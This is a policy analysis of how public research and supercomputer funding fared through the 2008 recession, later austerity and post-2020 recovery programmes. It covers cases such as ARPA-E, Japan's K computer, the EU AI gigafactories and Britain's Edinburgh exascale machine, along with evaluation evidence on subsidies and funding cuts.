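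The Advanced Research Projects Agency–Energy (ARPA-E) funds energy research too risky for companies, and is modelled on DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Congress authorised it in August 2007 with up to $300 million for the first year, but appropriated nothing, and the Bush administration requested no money the year after. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Advanced Research Projects Agency*, the Recovery Act provided the agency's first $400 million, and the regular budget added $15 million.

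By then ARPA-E had a strong sponsor in Steven Chu, a physicist who had served on the National Academies committee that proposed the agency and who became energy secretary in January 2009. The agency opened its first competition that April and announced its first projects by November. ARPA-E's 2011 budget request, *Energy Transformation Acceleration Fund*, describes about 60 percent of the first 37 projects as ideas that companies had thought of but were not pursuing. The companies had the staff and facilities but lacked capital. This fits the theory that recessions hurt research by restricting credit, although the agency had an interest in describing its grants that way.

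ARPA-E received no new money for 2010 and used what was left of its stimulus funds. It requested $300 million for 2011. ITIF's *ARPA-E's (Semi) New Lease on Life* (2011), from a Washington think tank, describes proposals in Congress to cut ARPA-E's budget by $250 million and then to abolish the agency. The agency received $180 million, about 13 percent less than its average annual funding over its first two years. *ARPA-E Projects*, a federal data page, lists its 2012 funding as $275 million.

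This is a better example of stimulus changing what a state does than anything in Japan's Basic Plan. The agency had existed only on paper for a year and a half, and the emergency money gave it staff and running projects that supporters could defend in 2011. Still, President Obama and Chu wanted the agency, so they might have found some money for it without a recession.

### Computers bought with stimulus money

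The Energy Department's computing office received $154.9 million from the 2009 stimulus. According to *ARRA Project Briefing* (Hitchcock, Helland and colleagues, 2009), projects had to be "shovel ready" and could not create costs for later budgets. These rules favoured upgrading existing machines over building new ones.

The clearest case is Jaguar, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. For $19.9 million, the laboratory replaced 37,376 four-core processors with six-core ones. This increased the main system's peak speed by 70 percent for less than a fifth of the system's original price. In November 2009, nine months after the Act became law, Jaguar became the world's fastest computer at 1.759 petaflops (quadrillion calculations a second), according to DOE Pulse's *Jaguar ranked world's fastest supercomputer* (2009). The laboratory could easily justify the purchase,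 because researchers had asked that year for 2.03 billion processor-hours from a programme that had only 470 million to give.

The rest of the $154.9 million went mostly to research. In *ASCR ARRA Update*, Polansky and Hitchcock (2010) list $66.8 million for a fast experimental network, $33 million for testing cloud computing, $30 million for scientific software and mathematics, and $5.2 million for future computer designs.

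The Act provided $170 million for climate modelling, including a supercomputer for the weather and climate agency NOAA (NOAA, 2010). The machine, Gaea, cost $73 million and was also installed at Oak Ridge, which already had the building and the specialists. According to NOAA's *Superfast 'Gaea' supercomputer helps scientists model the Earth's climate* (2012), an upgrade then brought it to about one petaflop, eight or nine times NOAA's previous research capacity. The upgrade came almost three years after the recession ended.

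Jaguar, Gaea and the cloud test together cost about $126 million, or 0.7 percent of the Act's research money. Computing and networking research of all kinds received $706 million, or 3.9 percent of the Act's civilian research money. Its share of regular civilian research budgets was 4.2 percent, so the stimulus did not shift American research towards computing.

### China's package and Tianhe-1A

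China announced a stimulus of 4 trillion yuan, about $586 billion, in November 2008. In a breakdown published the following March, the government assigned 370 billion yuan, or 9 percent, to innovation and industrial restructuring. This category covered modernising old factories as well as research, so the figure does not show how much was meant for research alone. Transport and power networks got four times as much. The central government planned to pay only 1.18 trillion yuan of the total and left most of the rest to local governments, state firms and bank loans.

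The government also brought forward spending on its science "megaprojects", which included chips, large aircraft and new medicines. It had already chosen them in a 2006 science plan that ran to 2020, so the stimulus changed the speed of the programme more than its contents.

Tianhe-1A may look like a product of the stimulus. China's National University of Defense Technology unveiled the first version in October 2009 and a much faster one a year later, at a reported cost of about $88 million. The faster version then took first place in the TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of the world's fastest computers. TOP500's *November 2011* (2011) gives its speed as 2.566 petaflops, which made it almost 50% faster than Jaguar.

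But the stimulus probably did not cause the petaflop computer project. The research ministry's 863 programme, a state fund for advanced technology, had already made such a machine one of its goals for 2006 to 2010. The first version also appeared less than a year after the stimulus was announced, which is hardly enough time to design and build it from nothing.

The stimulus may still have made the project easier to pay for. A development zone in Tianjin, the city that hosts the machine, provided a large part of the money, and Chinese cities could borrow very easily in 2009 and 2010. With less credit, Tianjin might have paid for a smaller computer. It is hard to establish whether any of Tianjin's contribution counted towards the 4 trillion yuan, because local governments relabelled many existing projects as stimulus.

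The university could also build quickly because it bought its main processors from American companies. The ranking lists Intel processors and Nvidia GPUs for both Tianhe-1A and Nebulae, another Chinese machine in the top four. Buying abroad avoided the problem that had held up Soviet computing, at least while the American suppliers were willing to sell.

### The K computer and the budget review

Japan's stimulus was large too. Its 2009 supplementary budget was about 14 trillion yen, including 1.35 trillion for science and technology, according to the trade newsletter Instrument Business Outlook. That is more than the estimated 1.1 trillion yen of supplementary science money in 1998. The 2009 money included 270 billion yen for a new advanced research fund, which Japan's main business federation had proposed. The Japan Times' *Funding for scientific research* (2009) warned that officials might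 invent projects just to use up the money in such funds.

The Democratic Party of Japan won the election that August. It had promised free high schools and monthly child allowances, and as The Japan Times' *Undoing a budgetary tangle* (2009) reported, it decided to suspend 3 trillion yen of the stimulus. The government later cut the research fund to 150 billion yen, taking back money that Japanese scientists had not yet been able to spend.

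The new government also reviewed more than 400 programmes in public hearings. One of them was the K computer, which the state research institute RIKEN had been developing since 2006 as a successor to the Earth Simulator. The plan combined two kinds of processor. Fujitsu was responsible for the scalar processors, which are general-purpose, while NEC and Hitachi designed the vector processors, which suit tasks such as simulating the atmosphere.

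The recession had affected the project six months earlier, when two of its suppliers withdrew. NEC left in May 2009 to cut costs, and Hitachi followed, according to Space Daily's *Japan's NEC to exit supercomputer project* (2009). In a statement quoted in eWeek's *NEC Quits Supercomputer Project*, NEC said the investment needed for the manufacturing phase would significantly reduce its earnings that year. NEC was making losses and would not pay its share, although the state was still willing to fund its own. Any public computing project that relies on a partner's own capital could lose that partner in the same way.

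RIKEN dropped the vector part and continued with Fujitsu. The planned cost still rose, according to figures from Japan's Cabinet Office.

| Date | Plan | Total cost, billion yen | 10 petaflops due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before May 2009 | Scalar and vector parts | 115.4 | June 2012 |
| October 2009 | Scalar only, with a better internal network and a faster schedule | 123.1 | November 2011 |
| December 2009 | Scalar only, after the budget review | 112.1 | June 2012 |
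| December 2011 | Scalar only, final budget | 111.1 | Achieved in November 2011 |

Removing the vector part saved about 12 billion yen. The ministry then added 9 billion for the network and 11 billion to finish early, aiming to secure first place in the world ranking.

Government science advisers backed the October plan, according to the Cabinet Office of Japan's *Opinion on the Fiscal 2010 Budget Request for the Next-Generation Supercomputer*. One argued that if the state stopped because NEC had, Japan would appear to have no firm policy on the technology. Another warned that engineers would disperse and be hard to replace. An outside expert thought a machine with only one type of processor should cost less.

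The review panel was more hostile, and on 13 November it recommended cutting the next year's funding so deeply that the project would almost stop, arguing that taxpayers could not easily see the benefit. One panel member, the politician Renho, became famous for asking why Japan could not settle for second place. But the panel's recommendation was not binding, and within days the deputy prime minister said on television that he would reconsider the matter.

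Scientists protested this and other recommended cuts. Nobel laureates and university presidents held press conferences, and the science ministry received more than 150,000 e-mails within a month, according to Physics Today's *Cuts to science budget moderated in Japan* (2010). In December the government gave the supercomputer programme 22.8 billion yen for 2010, slightly less than the ministry had requested but 20 percent more than the previous year.

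The Cabinet Office of Japan's *On the Change to the Next-Generation Supercomputer Plan* (2010) lists two main concessions that the ministry made in return. The project gave up the 11 billion yen for finishing early, and the ministry promised to link the machine to university computers across the country, which it expected to raise the number of users from about 1,000 to 20,000. Ministers could then report a saving and a broader public benefit, while RIKEN lost only money it had added a few months before. The government also authorised 49 billion yen in contracts over three years, which protected the project from another review the following autumn.

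In June 2011 the unfinished K computer took first place with 8.162 petaflops, more than three times the speed of Tianhe-1A, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2011). RIKEN (2011) announced that it reached 10.51 petaflops that November. The government had stopped paying to meet that early date, so the 11 billion yen for doing so had probably been unnecessary. The project had also met its 2007 goal of leading the June 2011 ranking, though not yet at the intended 10 petaflops, according to a later summary from the Cabinet Office of Japan.

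The K computer probably survived because its building was almost finished, Fujitsu was ready to manufacture, and scientists could easily rally around a famous machine. Programmes without these advantages did worse in the same budget. The government cut an important graduate-student programme by 21 percent, and total science and technology funding fell by 3.3 percent. Fame alone was not enough, though, since the government cancelled the GX rocket and kept only the development of its engine.

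### American caps and automatic cuts

American austerity began with the Budget Control Act of August 2011, which capped annual appropriations for ten years. According to *Federal R&D and Sequestration* (2012), by the American Association for the Advancement of Science, the caps allowed civilian programmes to grow from $501 billion in 2013 to $590 billion in 2021. That is about 2 percent a year, which would have kept civilian spending roughly flat after inflation.

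The law also required deeper, automatic cuts if a committee of Congress failed to agree on other savings. The committee failed, and the cuts, known as sequestration, began on 1 March 2013, leaving agencies seven months of the financial year to make them. AAAS estimated that agencies would have to cut $8.7 billion from research, 5.1 percent of civilian and 7.3 percent of military spending, according to MIT Technology Review's *R&D Faces Its Own Fiscal Cliff* (2013).

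The table shows what agencies committed each year. It uses *Federal obligations for research, development, and R&D plant, by agency* and *Federal obligations for research, by agency*, both from NCSES, the NSF's statistics office. The Recovery Act amounts are from Yamaner, and the 2010 amount is preliminary. "Research only" excludes spending on facilities and on development, which is mostly for weapons.

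| Fiscal year | All research, development and facilities, $ billion | From the Recovery Act | From other budgets | Research only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 129.1 | 0 | 129.1 | 53.9 |
| 2009 | 144.8 | 10.1 | 134.7 | 63.7 |
| 2010 | 147.0 | 9.1 | 137.8 | 63.7 |
| 2011 | 139.7 | 0 | 139.7 | 58.1 |
| 2012 | 140.7 | 0 | 140.7 | 62.0 |
| 2013 | 127.6 | 0 | 127.6 | 59.5 |

The total fell by $7.3 billion in 2011 because the stimulus had ended, although regular funding was still growing. It fell by another $13 billion in 2013 because regular funding was cut. About $10 billion of that cut was at the Department of Defense, according to *Latest figures show decline in federal funding for R&D, equipment, facilities* (2015). The department was also winding down two wars, so sequestration may not explain the whole amount.

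By 2013, total federal R&D funding was about 8 percent below its 2008 level after inflation, but funding for research alone was about 3 percent above it, so civilian science had kept a little of its gain. This did little to help laboratories that had expanded. The NIH lost $1.55 billion in 2013 and eliminated more than 700 new grants, according to The Scientist's *Science Setbacks* (2013).

The 2013 decline lasted more than one year. In the inflation-adjusted series in NCSES's *Federal R&D Obligations Declined 2.1% in FY 2023*, federal R&D obligations excluding facilities were still 11 percent lower in 2015 than in 2012.

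In computing, the cuts hit future machines hardest. The Energy Department's science office lost $215 million from a budget of $4.9 billion. Its director, William Brinkman, told Congress that it had cancelled research grants for next-generation supercomputers and put the projects of as many as 60 computer science students on hold, according to Physics Today's *DOE science chief laments budget cuts* (2013). He warned that China, Japan and the European Union all aimed to be first to build a computer a thousand times as powerful as existing machines. America's rank in supercomputing did not reveal the cuts. Two American computers, Sequoia and Titan, had ranked first in the world in turn during 2012, because the government had ordered them before the caps took effect.

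### Germany, Spain and Greece

European governments also spent more at first. *Impact of the Crisis on research and Innovation Policies* puts the turning point at 2011 on average, but national experiences differed greatly.

Germany's federal and state governments agreed in 2005 to raise the budgets of the large research organisations by 3 percent a year. In 2009, during the country's worst recession since the war, they promised increases of 5 percent a year from 2011 to 2015. That year's stimulus added about €900 million for research in small and medium-sized companies. In 2010 the federal government announced savings of about €80 billion over four years but exempted education and research, which were to receive an extra €12 billion. Government research budgets rose by roughly a fifth between 2008 and 2012.

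Spain's central government research budget peaked at about €9.7 billion in 2009 and fell to about €5.9 billion in 2013, a cut of nearly 40 percent. These figures exaggerate both the rise and the fall, because more than half of the budget consisted of loans, many of which nobody took up. But grants and the budgets of public research institutes also shrank, and the government left many posts vacant when researchers retired. Spain still installed a new national supercomputer, MareNostrum 3, in 2012 and 2013. It cost a little over €20 million, less than half a percent of one year's research budget, and could use an existing site in Barcelona.

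Greece had the deepest crisis, with output shrinking by about a quarter between 2008 and 2013. It lost access to normal borrowing in 2010, and its research institutes came to depend more on EU funds. Total Greek research spending fell in euros but rose from about 0.7 to 0.8 percent of GDP, because GDP fell faster.

### What separated the countries

Borrowing costs explain much of the difference in research budgets within Europe. In 2012 Germany paid about 1.5 percent interest on ten-year loans and Spain about 6 percent, while Greek rates averaged more than 20 percent. Germany could exempt research from its spending cuts because nobody was forcing it to cut quickly. Spain and Greece had to satisfy lenders and the EU, and research grants were among the easier things to cut. This agrees with the regression evidence that research budgets depend on the state of the public finances.

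But interest rates alone would not have predicted what the United States or Japan did. The United States borrowed at less than 2 percent in 2012 and still cut research, because Congress had made the deficit its main concern and the automatic cuts applied to most programmes regardless of merit. Japan borrowed at under 1 percent, despite having the largest debt of all relative to its economy, and its government reviewed science spending mainly to pay for schools and families.

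Existing plans had the most influence on what governments bought. Jaguar, Tianhe-1A and the K computer all had hardware or development plans before the crisis, and Congress had authorised ARPA-E in 2007. Plans protected later funding only when they were binding. Germany's pact committed the federal and state governments to fixed yearly increases, while the American doubling plan was a White House projection that Congress could ignore.

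The effect of political sponsors is harder to assess, because successful programmes tend to attract them. Chu probably helped ARPA-E through 2011. In Spain, a new government abolished the science ministry in December 2011 and moved its work to the economy ministry. But the cuts had begun while research still had its own minister, so having a sponsor in cabinet did not prevent them.

### Does a funding cliff follow?

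*Academic research, DOE facilities are buoyed by recovery act* (Physics Today, January 2010) raised the question of what would happen when the stimulus money for basic research ran out. American agencies had by then committed nearly all of it. Later evidence partly supports the concern behind that question. Stimulus money does run out, often abruptly. The NSF committed $1.8 billion in stimulus money to research in 2009 and only $38 million in 2010, so its total research commitments fell by 23 percent even though its regular funding rose by 9 percent.

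Germany and China did not cut technology spending below its old level after their stimulus. Chinese government spending on science and technology rose from about 260 billion yuan in 2008 to about 560 billion in 2012, with no drop after the package ended. In Spain and the United States, total spending did fall below its starting level, when they cut regular budgets to reduce deficits. Stimulus added to those deficits, but the recession added more in both countries.

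For computing, the size of the funding cliff depends on what the money bought. Putting new chips in an existing machine, as was done with Jaguar, adds little to later budgets, while a new computing centre needs power, staff and eventually replacement hardware. The American rule against leaving bills for later years partly avoided this problem, but it also steered money away from new sites, which a large expansion of compute would require.

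## What evaluations of emergency technology funding found

Evaluations try to estimate what would have happened without government funding, usually by comparing recipients with similar companies, places or researchers that received nothing. Spending figures alone can't show this, because a company that wins a research grant in a recession might otherwise have paid for the same project itself, and a laboratory that loses its grant might find another sponsor.

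### Finding a twin for each company

*The Impact of R&D Subsidies During the Crisis* (Hud and Hussinger, 2014) studied German companies with 5 to 249 employees from 2006 to 2010. The research ministry awarded competitive grants covering at most half the cost of a project. Companies with a grant spent an average of €406,000 a year on research, compared with €40,000 for companies without one. Much of that gap was not caused by the grants. The winners already had about ten times as many patents per employee, and 85 percent of them exported, compared with 47 percent of the others.

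To remove such differences, Hud and Hussinger estimated each company's chance of winning a grant from its size, age, patents, exports, credit rating, industry and other characteristics. They then paired each grant holder with the company that had the most similar chance but received no public research money, in the same year and the same part of Germany, east or west. The paired companies spent €177,000 a year on research, and the grant holders spent €224,000 more. About €83,000 of the difference was the grant itself, and the other €141,000 was the grant holders' own money, or €1.70 for each euro of subsidy.

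The method can only match companies on recorded data. A company that already planned to expand its research is more likely to apply for a grant, but no database lists such plans, so some of the €141,000 may not be due to the grant.

### Crowding out in 2009

Public money crowds out private money when recipients respond by cutting their own spending. A recession could make this less likely, since companies that can't borrow may have no other way to pay for research. It could also make it more likely, since those companies have urgent uses for any cash a grant frees up.

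In Germany the second effect seems to have been stronger. In 2006 grant holders spent €215,000 more of their own money on research than their twins did, but in 2009 only about €66,000 more. The final version of the study, Hud and Hussinger (2015), instead reports crowding out in 2009, followed in 2010 by a positive effect that was still smaller than before the crisis. The two versions disagree about whether the grants added any private research in 2009, but in both the grants worked worst that year, which was also when the ministry spent most on them, €435 million compared with €221 million in 2006.

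Hud and Hussinger checked whether the ministry had lowered its standards to spend the extra money. Companies that won their first grant during the crisis looked much like earlier winners, so they attribute the weaker effect to the companies' behaviour, such as using their own cash to keep staff. Another possible explanation is that some companies received more than they could spend on additional research at short notice, since the number of projects rose by only 17 percent and the average grant grew by about two-thirds.

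A subsidy that crowds out private spending can still work as stimulus, because a company that keeps its engineers supports demand. Brautzsch and colleagues estimated this effect in a 2015 study of German research subsidies, summarised by Günther, Kristalova and Ludwig (2016), two of whom worked on it. The study used an input-output model, which traces how one company's spending becomes orders for its suppliers, and then for theirs. It estimated that research spending of €3.7 billion raised total sales by 2.1 times that amount and value added by 1.9 times, or about €7 billion. The study also reports that the programme raised GDP by 0.5 percent in 2009, which is hard to reconcile with the value-added estimate, because €7 billion is roughly 0.3 percent of a year's German GDP.

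An input-output model has no comparison group and treats all the spending as new, although companies paid almost two-thirds of the project costs themselves. If they would have spent their share anyway, only about €1.3 billion was new, and the gain in value added shrinks to about €2.5 billion. Timing was also a problem, because the German economy was recovering quickly by 2010 and the subsidies were adding to an upswing.

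### Jobs that arrived after the recession

About a fifth of the direct government spending in America's 2009 Recovery Act went to green investments such as clean energy. *The Employment Impact of a Green Fiscal Push* (Popp, Vona and colleagues, 2021) compared local labour markets that received more of this money with those that received less. Most of the resulting jobs appeared between 2013 and 2017, four to eight years after the Act became law. They were manual jobs, mainly in construction and green work, and manual wages did not rise.

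The size of the effect is uncertain. The conference draft estimated about 10 lasting jobs per $1 million, but the published version by Popp and colleagues gives a range from zero to 25. The effect is hard to estimate partly because total employment was already growing differently in the places that later received more green money, though this problem doesn't affect the estimates for particular sectors and occupations. According to the draft, the money created about twice as many jobs as average in places where many workers already had the relevant technical skills.

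In *Discussion* (2021), the Harvard economist Chodorow-Reich points out that the government spent most of the clean-energy money late. The delay in job creation therefore does not mean that green projects take years to create jobs once the money arrives. Funding for large computers has the same gap between appropriation and payment.

### Temporary research grants

The Recovery Act also created an unusual test of whether extra research money goes to worse projects. The NIH, which funds medical research, funds proposals in order of their review scores until the money runs out. In 2009 and 2010 it used $1.7 billion of stimulus money to fund about 4,500 lower-ranked projects that reviewers had judged worthwhile but that it could not otherwise afford. *Project Selection in NIH* (Park, Lee and Kim, 2014) compared these with projects funded from the regular budget.

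Publications from the stimulus projects had 13.8 percent less citation impact per dollar, and the projects were 2.2 percentage points less likely to produce an article among the most-cited 5 percent. However, they produced about as many publications per dollar and were no more likely to produce none. The differences nearly disappeared after Park and colleagues accounted for team size, recent funding and the institution's record. The NIH could therefore expand quickly without much loss of quality, probably because reviewers had already assessed a queue of proposals.

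The evidence on jobs is weaker. According to The Scientist's *Job Creation NIH Style*, congressional auditors found that the NIH's 21,500 stimulus grants supported about one full-time position each. That figure counts people on the payroll and gives little indication of how many would otherwise have been out of work. Park and colleagues found that, other things being equal, experienced grant holders were more likely to receive stimulus funding than regular funding. Many of these laboratories therefore probably had other money.

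Interruptions to ordinary NIH grants suggest what may happen to laboratory staff when emergency funding ends. *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (2024) uses tax and earnings records to follow people in laboratories that depended on a single standard NIH grant. When funding lapsed for more than 30 days, the probability that a person was not working in the United States rose by 3 percentage points, or 40 percent. About half of those who stopped working there appear to have left the country permanently. The end of a stimulus grant could do more damage because the money does not come back, but laboratories know the end date in advance and can prepare.

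### When a field loses its funding

In 2004 the US government cut DARPA's funding for university computer science from $214 million to $123 million, partly on the grounds that companies were paying for more university research. Babina, He and colleagues (2023), in *Cutting the Innovation Engine*, cite this decision as an example of a long federal retreat from research funding, and study the effects of such cuts. They looked for narrow fields, such as cardiovascular disease research, in which federal funding fell by at least 40 percent in one year and later recovered. They found 61 between 2001 and 2017, and compared about 1,300 people at 22 universities who had relied on funding in those fields with 16,700 whose fields had no such cut.

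After a cut, a field's funding typically recovered in less than three years, but the researchers' own federal funding fell by 28 percent and stayed lower. They published about 15 percent fewer papers, a decline that began two or three years after the cut, and the lost papers tended to be more basic and more cited. They also became about 30 percent less likely to work at a university.

The researchers' chance of starting a high-technology company fell by about 80 percent, and the effect grew over time. This estimate is very imprecise because only about 0.23 percent of the researchers started one in a given year, or three people in a group of 1,300. Within the margin of error, the fall could be as small as 13 percent.

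By contrast, a researcher's chance of being named on a patent roughly doubled, starting in the second year, although the additional patents tended to be of lower quality. Babina and colleagues attribute the increase to companies replacing some of the lost federal money, since corporate sponsors often claim the rights to the results. A government that cuts university research funding in a recession might therefore see patents rise and wrongly conclude that the cut did no harm.

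A larger and more lasting cut, to American military funding of university research, had similar effects. This funding fell by nearly two-thirds by the mid-1970s and never fully recovered. According to Gross's *Retreating from Science*, young scientists who had depended on it were more likely than their peers to leave universities, often for industry. In the technologies most exposed to the cut, defence patents that drew on science rose at first and then went into a long decline.

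### Productivity after a decade

The broadest estimate comes from *The Returns to Government R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2023), which covers the research appropriations of five large American agencies from 1947 to 2019. Fieldhouse and Mertens read budget documents, committee reports and newspapers to find out why each of 257 significant changes in appropriations happened. Only 46 were responses to short-term economic conditions, including the NIH's stimulus money and its expiry. They excluded these 46 because a recession can itself affect productivity, and used the rest to measure the effects of research funding.

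Fieldhouse and Mertens's classification is evidence of how governments behave in downturns. Only 46 of 257 large changes in American research funding had much to do with the state of the economy, and those included both increases and cuts. But the other 211 include cuts made to reduce long-term deficits, such as the automatic cuts of 2013, so the figure of 46 understates how far public finances influence research budgets.

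The study measures results by total factor productivity, the output that businesses get from a given amount of labour and capital. If Congress raises civilian research funding enough to increase the government's total stock of research by 1 percent, productivity does not change significantly for several years. It is about 0.2 percent higher by the fifteenth year, and the gain is clearest between years 8 and 15. Military research shows no such long-run gain. The implied return on civilian research is 140 to 210 percent, well above comparable estimates for public infrastructure.

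These results offer little evidence about buying computers, because Fieldhouse and Mertens mainly measure research work and software. The American accounts they use record most spending on major research facilities and equipment as ordinary investment in structures and equipment, so their measure of research would largely exclude a new supercomputer.

### Compared with the life of a chip

The table compares these lags with the three-to-six-year working life of AI chips, assuming a new machine enters service about three years after parliament approves the funding.

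| Years after the funding decision | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0–1 | Companies adjust their own research spending |
| 2–3 | University patents and publications begin to change |
| About 3 | The new machine opens |
| 4–8 | Most jobs from the green stimulus appear |
| 6–9 | The machine's chips need replacing |
| 7 onwards | The number of new science and engineering doctorates rises |
| 8–15 | Business productivity rises measurably |

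A machine that follows the average pattern for research would therefore be obsolete before its effect on productivity was clear, though discoveries made with it could still be useful. The government would have to decide whether to replace the chips before it knew whether the first set had been a good investment, relying on earlier signs such as demand for computing time and the quality of publications. If that decision falls in a downturn, a finance ministry can truthfully say that nobody has shown any economic benefit yet.

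AI could shorten the lag because companies can put software to use faster than a new material or drug. The estimates can't show whether it would, since they average over seven decades of very different research.

### What carries over to hardware

Public funding probably crowds out private spending on compute whenever the state pays private users or builders. A start-up may use a cloud computing voucher for capacity it would otherwise have paid for itself, and a large technology company may accept a subsidy for a data centre it already intended to build. The risk is lower for a public machine that serves university researchers who could never afford commercial prices.

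The NIH result also seems to apply, at least to the allocation of computing time. With a queue like the one for Oak Ridge's computers in 2009, a larger machine could probably serve many more good projects before quality fell much, but a country that builds a machine before finding users can't assume this.

The findings about interrupted careers apply to people and laboratories. A one-month gap in pay can drive a scientist abroad, but ordering chips a month late does little harm. Delays do more harm once the chips are installed. If a state leaves servers with a five-year life idle for six months because it can't pay for staff or power, it loses a tenth of their useful life, and the most valuable tenth if this happens at the start.

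None of these studies measures the value of one large machine. Their methods estimate what an additional grant achieves by comparing many similar recipients, some with funding and some without. The economist Matt Clancy warns in *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth* that even careful results from one programme may not represent public research funding in general. The problem is worse for a unique facility. The Recovery Act helped to pay for a building in northern Minnesota to house a 15,000-ton neutrino detector, which Physics Today reported was well under construction by January 2010. No similar detector went unfunded that year, so an evaluator has nothing to compare it with. A national supercomputer presents the same problem, and comparing regions would not help much because its users are spread across the country.

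Evaluators could instead compare researchers who narrowly won time on a public machine with those who narrowly missed it. That would show what additional computing time is worth to a project near the cut-off, but whether the country should have built the machine also depends on the projects far above the cut-off and on what else the money could have bought.

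## AI compute programmes paid from public budgets

Since 2020, the pandemic and then rising interest rates have put pressure on governments that buy AI computing through their budgets. The economies discussed here mostly kept growing after 2020, so their governments' decisions are better evidence of how states treat compute when money is tight than of how they treat it in a recession.

### Europe's recovery money

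In July 2020 EU leaders agreed to borrow jointly to pay for recovery from the pandemic. The main fund, the Recovery and Resilience Facility, offered member states more than €700 billion in grants and loans, and each country had to spend at least 20 percent of its share on digital projects. Italy received the most, about €194 billion.

Plans for Leonardo, the supercomputer that a consortium of Italian universities runs in Bologna, predate this fund. EuroHPC, the EU's joint supercomputing body, chose the site in June 2019, before the pandemic, and the EU and the Italian state split the cost of about €240 million. Leonardo opened in November 2022 with almost 14,000 Nvidia GPUs and ranked fourth in the world.

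Recovery money paid for Italy's national supercomputing centre, ICSC, which received about €320 million from 2022. The centre spent it on equipment, including an upgrade to the Leonardo supercomputer, and on researchers with fixed-term contracts. Greece used recovery money for its share of a new supercomputer, Daedalus.

Joint borrowing helps explain why these countries could afford such projects. In 2021 the EU borrowed at its own low rates and passed the money on, so Italy could set up a computing centre even though its output had recently fallen by 9 percent and its public debt was about 150 percent of GDP. This is good evidence that borrowing limits, rather than a lack of interest in technology, held southern Europe back during the euro crisis, when its governments paid far more to borrow.

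The fund has almost closed. Countries had to meet their last agreed milestones by 31 August 2026, and the European Commission has until the end of December to make the final payments. ICSC will need other income to keep its researchers. Funding for hardware is more secure, because EuroHPC has since chosen 19 AI-focused supercomputing centres, called "AI Factories". Italy and the EU share the cost of the one in Bologna, about €430 million.

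### The gigafactories

The gigafactories are much larger than the AI Factories. The Commission announced them in February 2025 and planned to invite formal bids by the end of that year, but it first needed a new regulation. The call for up to seven sites opened on 30 July 2026. The Commission wants the sites running by mid-2028, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026).

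The EU's AI gigafactory programme has far less money committed than planned. Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories* puts the target at more than €10 billion of public money and another €20 billion from companies. According to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026), the EU has committed only €1 billion, from its current budget. A further €4 billion depends on the budget that starts in 2028, which member states have yet to adopt. Member states must at least match the EU's contribution. Le Monde Informatique's *L'UE lance un appel à projets pour créer jusqu'à 7 gigafactories* reports that France planned to contribute €100 million. That is a tenth of the minimum that member states must together provide for the first phase.

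The regulation allowed the EU and its member states either to help pay for construction or to commit to buying computing time, and they chose to buy time. The EU will buy time worth at most 17 percent of the cost of a site's computing infrastructure. For a site costing €4.5 billion, with three-quarters of that spent on computing infrastructure, the EU's maximum would be about €570 million. With equal matching from member states, the public share would be about a quarter of the total cost. The €1 billion now committed would cover fewer than two complete sites on these terms, though it could support more because each site starts with a smaller first phase.

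This arrangement delays most of the public cost until a site is running, which suits governments that are short of money now, but it requires a private consortium to finance construction. If a recession came in 2027, the government might keep its promise while the consortium's lenders withdrew, as NEC did from the K computer project. The consortium would also find it harder to attract the commercial customers it needs for the rest of its capacity.

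### Britain cancels a supercomputer, then revives it

In March 2023, Britain's Conservative government promised £900 million for an exascale supercomputer, capable of a quintillion calculations a second, and for the AI Research Resource, a group of machines for AI researchers and start-ups. That October the government chose Edinburgh as the site for the exascale machine and planned to begin installing it in 2025. By the July 2024 election, it had promised £800 million for the Edinburgh machine and £500 million to expand the AI Research Resource, which already had £300 million.

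The new Labour government shelved both the £800 million and the £500 million projects in August 2024, the BBC reported in *Government shelves £1.3bn UK tech and AI plans*. The science department said the previous government's spending plans contained no new money for either, according to The Herald. Peter Kyle, then science secretary, told a parliamentary committee that the Edinburgh project "did not exist in the first place", as Times Higher Education reported in *Kyle* (2024).

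The minister's claim that the computer was unfunded had some basis, because the spending plans he inherited ended in March 2025 and most of the bills would have arrived later. But the government could have funded it in its own first budget if it had wanted to. The chancellor, Rachel Reeves, had just announced a £22 billion shortfall in that year's public finances and was also cancelling road schemes. The computer was easy to cut because it had not been ordered, although the University of Edinburgh had already spent £31 million preparing a building for it.

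The earlier £300 million for the AI Research Resource survived, most likely because the department had already distributed it. The cancelled projects had similar aims and answered to the same minister, but they were at an earlier funding stage. Most of the £300 million paid for Isambard-AI, a £225 million machine in Bristol with about 5,400 Nvidia chips, which opened fully in July 2025.

Coveney and Highfield (2024), in *The UK can't continue its shambolic stop-go approach to supercomputing*, called for a long-term plan that would not depend on political whim. The government changed its mind ten months later, in June 2025, when the Treasury confirmed up to £750 million for a national supercomputer in Edinburgh. Days earlier, the prime minister had promised £1 billion to expand the country's AI computing power twenty-fold. The official reasons were to give researchers and start-ups the computing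 power they needed and to make Britain an "AI-maker" (quoted in *Edinburgh University supercomputer to get £750m*, Scottish Financial Review, 2025). The UK government (2025) also promised to choose a size that represented value for money.

The Treasury's greater room to borrow for investment explains the reversal better than these reasons, none of which was new in 2025. In October 2024 Reeves changed the government's debt rule and added about £100 billion to planned capital spending over five years, while day-to-day budgets stayed tight. A supercomputer counts mostly as capital spending, so Edinburgh would probably have had a harder time getting the same sum for research salaries.

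EPCC, the university's supercomputing centre, announced in September 2026 that builders had completed the steel frame and were expanding the computer room's power capacity from 6 to 30 megawatts, of which the machine can use 24 (*AI Minister marks milestone on supercomputer build*, 2026). But the search for a supplier began only at the end of July 2026. EPCC expects the supplier to be chosen in early 2027 and the service to start in the first quarter of 2028.

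The state has therefore not yet contracted for the computer itself, which is probably the largest cost. If public finances worsened this winter, ministers could still order a smaller machine, though leaving the hall empty would be awkward for them.

The official pause lasted ten months, but the machine will open more than two years after the original installation date. One benefit of the delay, according to EPCC's director, Mark Parsons, is that scientists have had time to adapt their software to GPUs. At the rate of improvement that Pilz and colleagues found, the £750 million should also buy about 70 percent more performance than it would have two years earlier, though the machine will be further behind the leading systems.

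Researchers will also lose access to a national supercomputer for more than a year. UK Research and Innovation, the state funding agency, decided to close ARCHER2, in Edinburgh, in November 2026, before its replacement arrives. Parsons calls the decision inexplicable. The agency may want to save on running costs, but its reasons are unclear.

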